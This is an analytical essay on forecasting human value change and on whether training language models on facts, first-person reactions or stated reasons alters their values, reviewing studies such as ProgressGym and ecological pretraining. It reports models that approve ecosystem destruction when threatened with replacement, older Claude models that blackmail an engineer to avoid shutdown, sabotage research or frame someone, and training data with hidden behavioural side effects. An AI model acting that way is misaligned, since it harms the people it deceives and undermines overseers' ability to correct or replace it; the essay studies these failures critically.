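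To measure a model's values, the researchers gave it a long questionnaire and turned its answers into 19 numbers. These cover rules such as "do not deceive", considerations such as fairness and authority, and leanings towards traditional or modern worldviews. The closeness of two models depends on how nearly their lists of numbers point in the same direction, and its maximum is 1.

The formal problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that acts without seeing the full state of the world. Here the state is what people value, represented by the model of the current century, and each step lasts a century. The agent can't inspect the state, so it asks questions, observes the answers and adjusts its own values. A transition rule then gives the probability of each possible next state, and a utility function scores the whole run.

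The project sets three tasks. In PG-Follow, the agent has to match the values of the current century. In PG-Predict, it gets credit for matching the values of later centuries. In PG-Coevolve, the agent also influences people's values, because the model that represents people is trained on the agent's answers. An agent that repeats old values can then slow the change in people's values.

One kind of algorithm retrains the agent on each century's preferences as they arrive, and the other tries to forecast them. For a question with two possible answers, the forecasting algorithm records +1 when a century prefers the first and −1 when it prefers the second. If one century gives −1 and the next gives +1, a straight line through those values reaches +3 for the century after, so the algorithm includes the preference for the first answer three times in the agent's training data. A second version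 fits a quadratic curve to three centuries and projects it two centuries ahead. The researchers choose the type of curve by hand.

On PG-Predict, which has a maximum score of 45, the best method made no forecasts and scored 31.7. It used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers without a second model to score them. With the same training, straight-line forecasts scored 31.3 and quadratic forecasts 30.1. Forecasting helped under the more common method, which does use a second model. When the agent started afresh each century, the score rose from 16.8 without a forecast to 27.2 with a straight line and 29.5 with a quadratic curve. But training sometimes damaged a model so badly that it could not answer questions and scored zero, so these gains may partly reflect more stable training. In PG-Coevolve, the quadratic method won by only 39.0 to 38.6. The researchers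 report no margins of error and call the results exploratory.

### What the score counts as progress

The scoring rule for PG-Predict contains a bridge premise, because it gives more credit for being close to the last century than for being equally close to the first. For each century, the rule adds the agent's greatest closeness to that century or any later one. Suppose an agent's closeness to three successive centuries is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The greatest value from each century onwards is 0.9, so the agent scores 2.7. An agent with the same figures in reverse order scores 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5, or 2.0.

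Qiu and colleagues call this a measure of progress and describe their approach as strictly value-neutral because they make no assumption about which way values will move. But they treat whatever change occurs as progress, so if the twenty-first century had restored slavery, the rule would have rewarded an agent for anticipating it.

They also recognise that new moral concepts seem to have driven much of past progress, and that extrapolation is poorly suited to producing new concepts. A curve fitted to medieval answers about the duties of lords and servants might predict milder lords, but not produce the idea that nobody should be a serf. They suggest that AI systems might help with moral philosophy directly, which would require the systems to judge reasons as well as follow trends.

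### Later work on lock-in and changing values

The project's lead researcher later studied how lock-in might happen, in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations and from an AI adviser, which learns its estimate from theirs. They don't allow for the adviser partly repeating their own opinions, so they count the same evidence repeatedly. With 100 people, the group becomes certain of a false answer if the adviser and each person give the other's opinion more than a tenth of the weight they give their own. Evidence from real ChatGPT conversations was mixed. The variety of ideas in users' messages fell after some new versions appeared, but in some cases it rose over time. The model is a reason to be wary of treating growing agreement on a norm as evidence for it, because people who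 take their views from a shared source will agree even if the source is wrong.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated a society in which the best values for people to hold keep shifting. People adjust towards this optimum, while their AI assistants pull them back towards the values they used to hold. In the simplest version, with the paper's standard settings and a steady drift, people trail the optimum by 0.04 units without that pull and by 0.08 units with it. This is a clear account of how a system could slow moral change, but the researchers define the optimum as whatever values bring people the most utility in their circumstances, so in a society where people prospered by approving of slavery, it would include that approval. The researchers say they make no prescriptive ethical claims and that resisting social change can sometimes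 be a moral necessity.

*Beyond Static Snapshots* (Pi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tried to forecast values over shorter periods by training models on the World Values Survey, an international survey repeated every few years. The models predicted the most common answer in groups such as middle-aged American women with higher education, using each group's previous answer and news events since then. They improved on untrained models by up to 31 per cent on familiar questions and 34 per cent on new ones. However, using only the most common answer can hide large changes and exaggerate small ones. A group counts as stable if support rises from 55 to 95 per cent, but as changed if it falls from 51 to 49 per cent.

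### Hiding the later years of a survey

In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) used the General Social Survey, which has recorded American opinion since 1972. Ghenis gave a language model the results up to a chosen year, told it that it was a social scientist living in that year, and asked it to forecast a later figure. Ghenis then compared the forecast with what the survey found.

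Leaving the later figures out of the prompt is not enough if the model learned them in training. *The Memorization Problem* (2025) found that GPT-4o could recall exact economic figures from before its training ended in October 2023. The cleanest test therefore asked GPT-4o about the 2024 survey, whose interviews began that April.

GPT-4o's forecasts were off by 4.8 percentage points on average, and Ghenis's chapter *Simulating Values* describes this as 2.2 times better than statistical baselines. That factor comes from a comparison with the historical average, which was off by 10.6 points. The historical average is easy to beat when opinion has been moving in one direction for fifty years. Straight-line extrapolation was off by 7.2 points, 1.5 times GPT-4o's error.

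GPT-4o failed on the question whose trend had seemed clearest. The proportion of Americans who said same-sex relations were "not wrong at all" had risen from 11 per cent in 1973 to 62 per cent in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69 per cent for 2024, with a range of 66 to 72, and the survey found 55. A straight line through the six figures in the prompt gives about 61, which would have been closer. (The chapter describes a fall of 17 points from a 2022 figure of 72 per cent, but that figure is hard to square with the 62 per cent that the preprint gives for 2021.)

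Part of the fall could come from a change in method, because the survey moved from face-to-face interviews to mostly online answers after 2020, and people may be franker online. But *America's Social Mirror* (2025), by NORC, which runs the survey, says the mix of methods in 2024 was similar to that in 2022. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) also reports a decline in a separate poll. The share of Americans who find gay and lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71 per cent in 2022 to 62 per cent in May 2026, mostly because Republicans changed their views. So at least some of the reversal was probably real.

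Newer models have trouble with reversals even when describing the past. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, how people in 40 countries would have answered the World Values Survey in particular years. The models placed most countries fairly close to their latest results. But the models reproduced only about half to two-thirds of the movement in the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction. Six countries, including Japan, India and Zimbabwe, had reversed course, and the models reproduced the reversal in four of the 24 model-country pairs.

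### Three curves through the same points

A forecaster can't read a reversal off the earlier figures. Suppose a survey finds that 20 per cent of people accept some practice in 1990, 40 per cent in 2000 and 60 per cent in 2010. Let *t* be the number of decades since 2000. Three different curves pass exactly through these points:

| Curve | Formula | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
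| Straight line | 40 + 20*t* | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Levelling off at 80 | 80 / (1 + 3^(−*t*)) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 72 |
| Forty-year cycle | 40 + 20 sin(90° × *t*) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

This is ordinary underdetermination, because a survey in 2020 could rule out at least two of the curves. Until then, a forecaster needs something besides the fit to choose among them. The straight line can't last, since it would pass 100 per cent after 2030. The cycle becomes less likely if young people accept the practice much more than old people do and keep their views as they age. But this relies on an assumption about causes, which can be wrong. In the 2024 General Social Survey, acceptance of same-sex relations fell by 10 points among people under 30.

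### When the forecast is right

Even a perfect forecast of future values would not show which values are right. In 1650 Virginia had only a few hundred African inhabitants, and some of them gained their freedom and owned land. In 1662 the colony's assembly ruled that a child would be enslaved or free according to its mother's status, and in 1705 it passed a comprehensive slave code. An adviser in 1650 who correctly foresaw the values of the 1705 lawmakers and adopted them would have given worse advice than one who foresaw nothing.

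The adviser needs a further premise, such as "later values are better", to turn a forecast into a norm. Virginia is a counterexample to that premise, at least for anyone who condemns slavery. *Simulating Values* relies on a more attractive premise and proposes aligning AI to what humanity would value after long reflection and without material scarcity. But surveys record what people think in a given year, whether or not they have reflected, so predicting surveys well is only weak evidence that a model can predict what people would value after reflection. The chapter concedes that deciding what counts as reflection requires its own assumptions.

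*Bounded Morality* (2026) explicitly defines moral progress as better performance against a fixed moral objective. History can show whether a society has come closer to that objective, but only after someone has chosen it.

### Whether injustice helped to end slavery

Some philosophers have argued that moral facts help explain events. Nicholas Sturgeon argued in "Moral Explanations" (1985) that people regularly give such explanations and that many of them are good. For example, Hitler's depravity helps explain what he did. Sturgeon also considered why strong opposition to slavery arose in Britain, France and North America in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when slavery was already thousands of years old. One answer historians had given was that slavery in the British and French colonies and the United States was much worse than earlier forms. If so, how bad it was helps explain why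 people turned against it.

In "The Arc of the Moral Universe" (1997), Joshua Cohen argued that slavery was unjust because it violated interests that everyone has in material well-being, autonomy and dignity, so nobody could reasonably have agreed to it. The same violation made slavery less stable, because enslaved people resisted it by working slowly, running away and rebelling. In Jamaica, as many as 60,000 of them joined a revolt at the end of 1831, and in 1833 Parliament passed an act to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire. The injustice also moved abolitionists who were not its victims. Cohen claimed that injustice contributed to the end of slavery, not that it guaranteed it.

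If Cohen is right, the direction of change is some evidence about which institutions are just, because unjust ones face a pressure that just ones don't. The reader who raised the odds that slavery is wrong on learning of its abolition assumed that abolition was more likely if slavery is wrong, and Cohen's argument would give a reason for that assumption.

Gilbert Harman set out the main objection in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). A physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber takes it as evidence of a proton, because the proton helps to explain the trail. Someone who sees children set fire to a cat judges at once that this is wrong. Harman argued that what the observer saw, together with their upbringing and psychology, is enough to explain this judgment. The actual wrongness of the act seems to add nothing to the explanation. Applied to slavery, the objection is that suffering,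 revolts, economic costs and abolitionists' beliefs fully explain abolition, whether or not slavery was unjust.

Sturgeon replied by asking what would have happened if the moral fact had been different. For slavery not to have been unjust, masters would have had to treat people very differently, and then there would have been less to rebel against. This is a good reply for someone who already thinks that injustice consists in such treatment. But Sepúlveda, who believed that some people ought by nature to obey others, could have accepted every fact about the Jamaican revolt and denied that it was evidence of injustice. Sturgeon answered that physicists also rely on background theory when they infer a proton from a trail. That seems right, and it means that history can support moral conclusions for people who bring some moral theory to it, but doesn't supply their first moral theory.

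The pressure Cohen describes also depends on how much power people have to resist. After the American Civil War, white Southerners used violence to help bring down the state governments that Black men had helped elect, resisting a change that made their society more just. Farm animals and people not yet born can't rebel, so Cohen's mechanism will put little direct pressure on any present practices that wrong them.

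### Progress as it looks from the present

In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), the British historian Herbert Butterfield criticised colleagues who divided the people of the past into friends and enemies of progress and so produced "the ratification if not the glorification of the present". Such historians praised Martin Luther, for example, as a founder of religious liberty, though he had not wanted religious liberty as they understood it. Butterfield thought it grew out of a long conflict between Protestants and Catholics, neither of whom had set out to create it.

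His criticism applies closely to a score that measures every century by its distance from later ones. Even aimless change looks like an approach to the present in hindsight. Suppose a coin toss moves a society's values one step left or right each century. The average squared distance between two centuries then equals the number of centuries between them. By this measure, the values of eight centuries ago will be 8 from today's, those of four centuries ago 4, and those of the last century 1. In the worldview scores of the ProgressGym models, distant centuries are also generally less alike than neighbouring ones. Qiu and colleagues interpret this as a trend of progress, but random drift would also produce the same pattern.

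The better evidence against pure drift is that many societies have moved in the same direction. Daryani and colleagues found that nearly all of the 40 countries they studied had moved towards less traditional values and more emphasis on tolerance and self-expression, which would be very unlikely if each country had drifted randomly and independently. But a shared cause, such as rising wealth or longer schooling, could have moved them the same way without making the new values correct. The countries also moved at such different speeds that their values grew further apart over the past four decades, according to research the paper cites.

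By most people's present standards, moral change has sometimes gone backwards. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, Napoleon restored it in 1802, and France abolished it again only in 1848. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and fewer than 1,400 in 1904, after a new state constitution imposed tests designed to exclude them. Cohen can accept these cases, since he claimed only that injustice contributes to change. But a system that learned from the latest direction of change in Paris in 1802 or New Orleans in 1904 would have learned to support slavery or disfranchisement. It would have done better in both places by following a longer trend, but only someone who already condemned these policies could have known to prefer the longer trend.

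*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) treats moral change as a reason for scepticism. It argues that any morality a developer chooses fixes the views of one period as if they were universal, and that it makes no sense to expect a stable moral compass from models trained on all of human writing. The first point is a fair warning, but disagreement between periods doesn't show that no period was right, just as old disputes about the cause of cholera didn't show that it had no cause.

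### Expecting to be wrong

The philosopher Evan Williams used past moral errors differently in "The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe" (2015), which Qiu and colleagues cite. He argued that nearly every past society did something terribly wrong without recognising it, so ours is probably doing so too. He added that a society can go wrong in many ways, because it has to be right about who counts morally, what is good for them and which duties it owes them, among other things. If it faced ten such questions and had a 95 per cent chance of answering each correctly, independently of the others, its chance of getting all ten right would be about 60 per cent.

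Past moral errors give us reason to doubt our present standards, though it may seem circular to identify the errors by those same standards. If our verdicts on the past are right, sincere and intelligent people have often made terrible mistakes, and we have little reason to think ourselves exempt. If the verdicts are badly wrong, we are making such a mistake now. The argument requires that moral judgments can be mistaken, which someone who thinks they only express attitudes might not accept.

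Williams's argument doesn't identify the present moral error. One reader will suspect factory farming, another abortion and a third the use of prisons. The argument also doesn't show that recent changes should go further, because one of those changes could be the mistake. It gives developers a reason to avoid making a system's values permanent, but it doesn't support projecting the last century's trend into the next.

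Williams thought that, whatever the answer, societies should put much more effort into investigating moral questions and should keep their institutions flexible enough to stop a practice quickly once they find it is wrong. Britain was not well prepared to end slavery quickly. To get abolition through in 1833, Parliament promised slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of a year's government spending, and required most of the people it freed to keep working for their former owners for several more years.

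## Whether teaching a model facts changes its values

Developers who doubt their own moral standards may hesitate to write them into a model. They could instead teach the model facts about the world and let it work out how to act. Northen and Wang (2026), in *Teach reality, not ethics*, tried this with ecology. They had found that many models express concern for ecosystems but, under pressure, approve of destroying them, for example when a user threatens to replace the model. So they continued pretraining existing models on documents about how people, living systems and AI depend on one another. They call the claims in these documents "empirical rather than normative".

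The trained models made far fewer destructive decisions. This seems at first to contradict the view that someone could accept every fact about a ruined fishery or pasture and still see no reason to conserve it.

### Ecological cases and decisions under pressure

The documents make three claims. Human welfare and working ecosystems support each other through pollination, soil, water and fisheries. Destroying a living system before anyone knows its value permanently removes options. AI systems also benefit from living things, because biology offers solutions to problems in materials, energy and algorithms.

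Northen and Wang searched large collections of scientific papers for relevant cases and used one language model to check them. Of the 2,653 cases that passed, another model, Claude Sonnet 5, rewrote 934 as "decision-relevant prose". The full training mixture was 11.97 million tokens, including other text that helps a model keep its earlier abilities.

In one test, models had to meet a quota using a source that damaged an ecosystem, a source that didn't, or both. Each model made 300 decisions, ten for each combination of five scenarios and six levels of pressure. The pressure ranged from a neutral request to threats of shutdown and orders to ignore side effects. Llama-3.3-70B made 70 harmful decisions before the training, all at the two highest levels of pressure, and none afterward.

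The results varied with the model and the form of the question. When Llama had to pick from a list of options, it chose a damaging one in all 22 scenarios at each of the two highest levels before training, and in 14 of the 22 afterwards. On the quota test, Qwen3.6-27B's harmful decisions fell from 105 to 3, but Qwen3-30B-A3B's fell only from 109 to 85.

One of the five quota scenarios checked whether the training had taught models to put nature above people. Children would go hungry that night unless the model drew its full quota from the ecologically damaging source, so holding back counted as the harmful choice. All the trained models that Northen and Wang report on fed the children at every level of pressure, as the untrained models had. This rules out a gross failure, but a single case with an obvious answer provides little evidence about harder conflicts between people and ecosystems.

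A more realistic test did not name the harm. Qwen3.6-27B played a risk analyst who had to approve or decline development proposals, 27 of which would do serious ecological damage for a modest gain. Without pressure, the untrained model declined 99 per cent of these. The trained model declined 74 per cent and approved most of the rest with conditions. Under a threat of replacement for missing a financing target, the untrained model declined only 16 per cent and the trained model 72 per cent. With an added instruction to sound green while acting on the numbers, the untrained model declined 4 per cent and the trained model 53 per cent.

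The training had drawbacks. The trained model invented facts about a case, such as species names or past incidents, in about one in four of the responses checked, versus about one in six for the untrained model. It also declined some sound projects that the untrained model approved under pressure.

### What the neutral control rules out

Any extra training on careful prose about decisions might make a model more careful. To test this, Northen and Wang wrote a second set of documents with the same length, style and structure but no living systems. The decisions in these documents harmed things such as computer systems and capital.

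They compared the two sets of documents on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using 40 scenarios that tempted it to sacrifice people, nature or AI. Before training on either set, the model found the option that protected all three in 22 scenarios. It found that option in 33 after training on the ecological documents and in 17 after training on the neutral ones. The drop from 22 to 17 could easily be chance. The gap between 17 and 33 is too large to be chance, at least as a difference between these two trained models.

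But Northen and Wang ran the control on only one small model, and each result in the paper comes from a single training run. They ran no neutral control for the 27-billion-parameter model in the risk-analyst test, so they can't rule out that other continued pretraining would have had the same effect there.

The control also removed both the ecological facts and any judgments about them. It is therefore good evidence that the subject of the documents mattered, but it can't show whether the effect came from the facts or the judgments. Separating the two would require an experiment like the one proposed for the invasion of Ethiopia, which keeps the facts the same and varies the commentary.

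### Where the norm entered

The documents contain facts from real papers, but several of Northen and Wang's choices made those facts favour one conclusion. Their checking model labelled 780 of the 934 cases as supporting the claims in the corpus, 78 as contradicting them and 76 as neutral. The ten-to-one ratio of supporting to contradicting cases might reflect the state of the science, but it might also reflect the search, which looked for papers similar to sample abstracts written by a model. An equally accurate collection could have included more cases like the Pontine Marshes near Rome, which Italy drained in the 1930s to turn malarial swamp into farmland.

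Northen and Wang also excluded material on openly moral grounds. They allowed no document to present human absence or deprivation as a good outcome, and they removed sample abstracts that implied landscapes benefit when people are absent. Such a benefit can be a matter of fact. For example, wolves are far more common in the evacuated zone around Chernobyl than in nearby nature reserves. Northen and Wang had a good reason for the rule, which was that they feared teaching models to prefer nature to people. But that reason is a norm, and they used it to choose which facts the models would read.

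The rewriting probably added further judgments. The documents were case reviews, analysis memos, explainers and advice. In the version matched to the neutral control, Northen and Wang describe about 8 per cent of them as cases where the cheaper option "legitimately wins", so those documents contain a verdict on what the decision-maker should have done.

The second claim, about irreversible choices, also depends on a valuation. Suppose draining a wetland would earn 10 units at any time, and there is a one in five chance that researchers will soon discover it prevents floods, a benefit worth 100 units. Waiting for the result gives 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28 units on average, compared with 10 from draining it now. The 100 units include preventing damage to other people's houses. A developer who doesn't count that damage could accept the same forecast and still drain the wetland.

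The appeal to the model's own interests is the most unusual part of the corpus. Northen and Wang argue that preserving living systems is "instrumentally rational" for an AI because it keeps more solutions available. This follows only if the AI should protect its own future capability. In the matched version, about 12 per cent of the documents were first-person documents about the agent's own interest. The proportion was the same in the neutral documents, so talk of self-interest in general does not explain the improvement.

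Self-interest is also a poor explanation of how the trained model behaved as a risk analyst. Under the prompt, the model would be replaced if it did not approve enough projects, so an agent that cared about its own future had an immediate reason to approve them. The distant benefit of a coral reef to AI research is a weak reason to reject a project that would destroy the reef. If the training did strengthen a model's concern for its own continued operation, that could be dangerous in other settings, where the model could avoid being replaced without destroying an ecosystem.

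Finally, the models' developers had already aligned them before the training, and Qwen3.6-27B declined nearly all the bad proposals when nobody pressed it to accept them.

### Why a changed model does not close the gap

Hume's Law concerns what descriptive premises entail, not how people or models will behave after reading them. A person might become kinder after a serious illness, but the medical facts don't entail a duty to be kind. Similarly, the fall from 70 harmful decisions to none is evidence about the documents' effects, but showing that the new decisions are right requires a further argument.

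Northen and Wang come close to this point when they discuss misuse. They acknowledge that someone could just as easily write documents with the opposite message, that nature is disposable. Training could then make a model protect wetlands or drain them, depending on the documents. A developer needs a norm to choose which documents to use, and checking them for accuracy would not provide one.

Facts can still properly change what a model does if it already has a norm. Suppose a model approves a project whenever the gain is greater than the expected loss. A trawler would earn 10 units by fishing over a coral bank, and the model counts permanent damage to the coral as a loss of 50. If it thinks the chance of permanent damage is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 5 and it approves. If it learns that the chance is 90 per cent, the expected loss rises to 45 and it declines, though its values haven't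 changed. But it would also decline if training left the chance at 10 per cent and raised the loss it assigns to permanent damage from 50 to 500, making the expected loss 50. An observer can't tell from the decision alone whether the model's estimate of the risk or its values changed.

The risk analyst's memos offer limited evidence that the training mainly changed how much weight the model gave to damage it could already recognise. One proposal came from a company that wanted a loan for heavy trawling gear, and described only broken orange and white "bushes" brought up in test tows. The untrained model recognised probable deep-sea coral and called it fragile and often protected, but approved the loan because "this ecological concern is irrelevant to our current operational mandate". Of its 121 approvals under pressure, 101 mentioned the target or the threat of replacement.

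New knowledge may also have contributed. The trained model declined the trawler loan partly on financial grounds, calling it "a financed liquidation of the asset it is meant to protect". Under the threat of replacement, it declined 80 per cent of the proposals whose ecological harm would also cost the lender money. But it also declined 61 per cent of the proposals whose harm would not cost the lender money, compared with 17 per cent for the untrained model, so better risk analysis can't be the whole explanation. A better test would state the damage and its probability in every proposal. If the trained model still declined more often, the difference would be in its priorities.

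### Compassion for animals

Other researchers have openly tried to change a model's values. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) wanted a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to show more compassion for animals. They trained it on documents after its first training and before its later training as an assistant, a stage they call midtraining. The documents used descriptive sentences and never told the model that it should care about animals. For example, they reported that research had found AI assistants naturally develop empathy for non-human beings, or that considering animal welfare leads to better results.

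These sentences are phrased as facts, but a program assembled them from templates. It picked an institution at random from a list of 50 and wrote that the institution had confirmed the finding. Brazilek and Tidmarsh could not trace each of their documents to a real paper, as Northen and Wang can. Their results therefore suggest that a descriptive sentence doesn't have to be true to change how a model acts.

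The model trained on documents about animals scored 76.8 per cent on 26 questions about the treatment of animals, while a model trained on compassionate answers to users' questions scored 40.4 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair, because the first model learned from about 5.1 million tokens of relevant text and the second from about 0.2 million. In a separate comparison with a model trained on documents about urban density, training on the animal documents also increased compassion towards people, even though those documents never mentioned people.

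The advantage faded when Brazilek and Tidmarsh then trained both models on ordinary instruction-following examples unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples, the models scored 47.9 and 41.7 per cent. After 5,000, they scored 52.2 and 51.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, tested whether the kind of later training matters. They started with a model that had learned from the animal documents and scored 60.2 per cent on an updated test. It scored 35.7 per cent after training on 5,000 examples of general helpful answers, and 65.2 per cent after training on 5,000 programming examples. Reinforcement learning lowered the score more, to 15.4 per cent when it rewarded helpfulness and 30.3 per cent when it rewarded programming.

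Training for helpfulness may displace compassion because both concern how to answer people, but the study can't establish this. It compared only helpfulness and programming, so it is unclear whether helpfulness examples are unusually harmful or programming examples unusually harmless. The helpfulness examples were also of uneven quality. After training on them, the model's score fell from 56 to 22 per cent even on control questions about things that can't suffer, so it may have lost ability in general. On a broader test of moral reasoning, the model trained on programming scored 25.5 points higher than the one trained on helpfulness in one run and only 2.8 points higher in another, apparently on the same 67 English questions.

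If the model had concluded from facts it learned that animals matter, one might expect it to keep that conclusion as long as it remembered the facts, since later training on writing summaries or answering general questions gives no evidence against them. Neither study checked whether the model still remembered the documents' claims, so it may have forgotten them. It may also have learned a habit of mentioning animal welfare, which new habits then replaced. Northen and Wang did not test whether later training of this kind would change their models' decisions.

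### Reactions that reveal a belief

Besides facts and explicit judgments, the historical record includes diaries and letters full of reactions, which can reveal beliefs their writers never state. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, using six beliefs about oneself from a theory used in cognitive behavioural therapy: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote 343 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2 per cent of them.

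Wu and colleagues trained ten models on these reactions, one belief at a time, then gave them a questionnaire with six possible replies to each situation. Some questions resembled the training examples, and others asked about other things, such as why an event had happened or what the person would do next. On these other questions, the models chose the reply that matched their trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before training. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not produce this effect.

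The change affected other tasks too. For three of the models, Wu and colleagues compared versions trained on "incapable" and "capable" reactions, using factual questions that both could answer correctly. When "I don't know" was also an option, the "incapable" version chose it about three to six times as often as the "capable" version.

They also presented the same sentences as someone else's thoughts, beginning "Sam thought". These sentences describe Sam and entail nothing about the model, but they still shifted the model's answers about itself. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were Sam's thoughts, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. Across the models tested, these other presentations produced between half and four-fifths of the shift that the model's own replies did.

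A historian can quote the Athenian envoys or Himmler without endorsing them, and a careful reader does not mistake the quotation for endorsement. The results for Sam suggest that a model trained to predict the next word may not fully separate the two. This is an extrapolation, since Wu and colleagues studied beliefs about the self, using short synthetic sentences that all reflected the same belief. Mixing in reactions based on another belief weakened the effect, and real archives are much more mixed than their training sets.

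### Giving the model reasons

Anthropic openly supplies its norms in a constitution, which describes how its model Claude should act and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used it to correct a failure in older Claude models. In fictional tests, these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

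Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations. Its average rate of misconduct on three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasons for the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. An action alone gives a model little guidance about new cases because it has many possible explanations, including a failure to notice the chance to cheat, and a stated reason rules some of them out.

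In another set of examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice in line with the constitution. Three million tokens of this advice brought the rate down to roughly 1 per cent, about the same result as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests. The most important step in making the advice was having Claude compare each answer with the constitution and rewrite it. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent. The norm was therefore an explicit part of the procedure.

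Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Some of the documents stated what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, and others stated what Claude tends to be like. Statements of the second kind can become true because the model learns from them, and so can the claim that AI assistants naturally care about animals. Training can't make a statement about Melos or the palms of Rapa Nui true, so training on what AI is like is a poor guide to what a model would learn from history.

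The improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, unlike the compassion for animals. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it supported what the documents had taught. The study also used only Anthropic's own models and tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test.

### A character's past conduct

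In the title of *Echoes of Deeds*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) use "moral history" to mean what a fictional character did earlier, not the historical record. They asked eight small models to act as someone such as Alex, who has received €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. The prompt first described an unrelated good, neutral or bad act by the same person. They did not train the models on any history.

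Replacing a bad past act with a good one raised the probability of the most moral choice by 0.1 to 15.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Good deeds usually had a larger effect than bad ones.

La Cava and Tagarelli treat Alex's past act as irrelevant to the decision about the money. It doesn't affect what Alex ought to do, but it does help predict what Alex will do, since someone who was honest last week is more likely to be honest today. A model playing Alex may just be predicting the character well. The experiment can't show whether reading about the past changes a model's own standards, and the effect lasts only while the description of the past act stays in the prompt.

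### Predicting what a dataset will do

Developers who want to teach a model facts without changing its values need to predict what training on a set of documents will do. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues tested how well people and models can predict this. They built an automatic search for small sets of questions and answers that look like ordinary training data but change a model's behaviour in an unrelated way. The search found 6,575 such sets, covering eight kinds of behaviour.

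In one of the eight, the model answers as if it lived in the nineteenth century or another past period. Ye and colleagues tested for this with 81 questions, such as what year it is and where most people buy their food. The small model they used in the search never gave such an answer before training. Eighty-five per cent of the datasets that produced this persona in the small model also produced it in all five other models they tried. They designed the search to avoid giveaway words such as "Victorian".

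Twenty-one machine-learning researchers then read examples from some of the datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each dataset would produce. Most datasets produced several, and Ye and colleagues accepted any of them as correct, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The researchers were right in 63 per cent of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, in 86 per cent. When only the behaviour the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21 per cent and the model 57 per cent, and random guessing would have scored 12.5 per cent.

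The 86 per cent figure overstates the model's ability. Two-thirds of the datasets in the study produced the same behaviour out of a possible eight, and most of the model's extra correct answers came from naming it. Someone who always gave that answer would have been right in about 67 per cent of trials, slightly more often than the researchers. The search also favoured datasets whose effects were hard to guess, so developers may find ordinary training data easier to judge.

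When Ye and colleagues repeated the training on 540 datasets from a later version of the collection, about a third no longer met their standard for producing the intended behaviour. Of the datasets that did work again, 96 per cent produced at least one other behaviour, which a developer who tests only for the intended change could easily miss. Because some effects did not recur when training was repeated, Northen and Wang's results, each from a single training run, also need repeating.

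The nineteenth-century persona also suggests how teaching a model facts might change its values. In an earlier experiment, which Ye and colleagues cite, Jan Betley and others trained a model to give outdated names for birds. It then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. People who used those bird names mostly wrote in the nineteenth century, so a model trained to use them may take on other traits of those writers, even though the names themselves entail nothing about the date. The researchers mainly asked the model about dates, technology and daily life, so it remains unclear whether such a model would also adopt the period's views on women or empire.

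Something similar could have happened with the ecological documents. People who write carefully about cold-water corals and drained wetlands usually want to protect them. A model trained on such prose might learn to answer as those writers would, without inferring anything from the facts. Northen and Wang's neutral control could not detect this, because changing the subject also changed the kind of writer. Researchers could test for it by asking the trained model about topics that the documents never mention but conservationists often agree on, such as garden pesticides or keeping wild animals as pets. If its answers also moved towards conservationists' views on those topics, it would probably have learned their outlook along with the facts.
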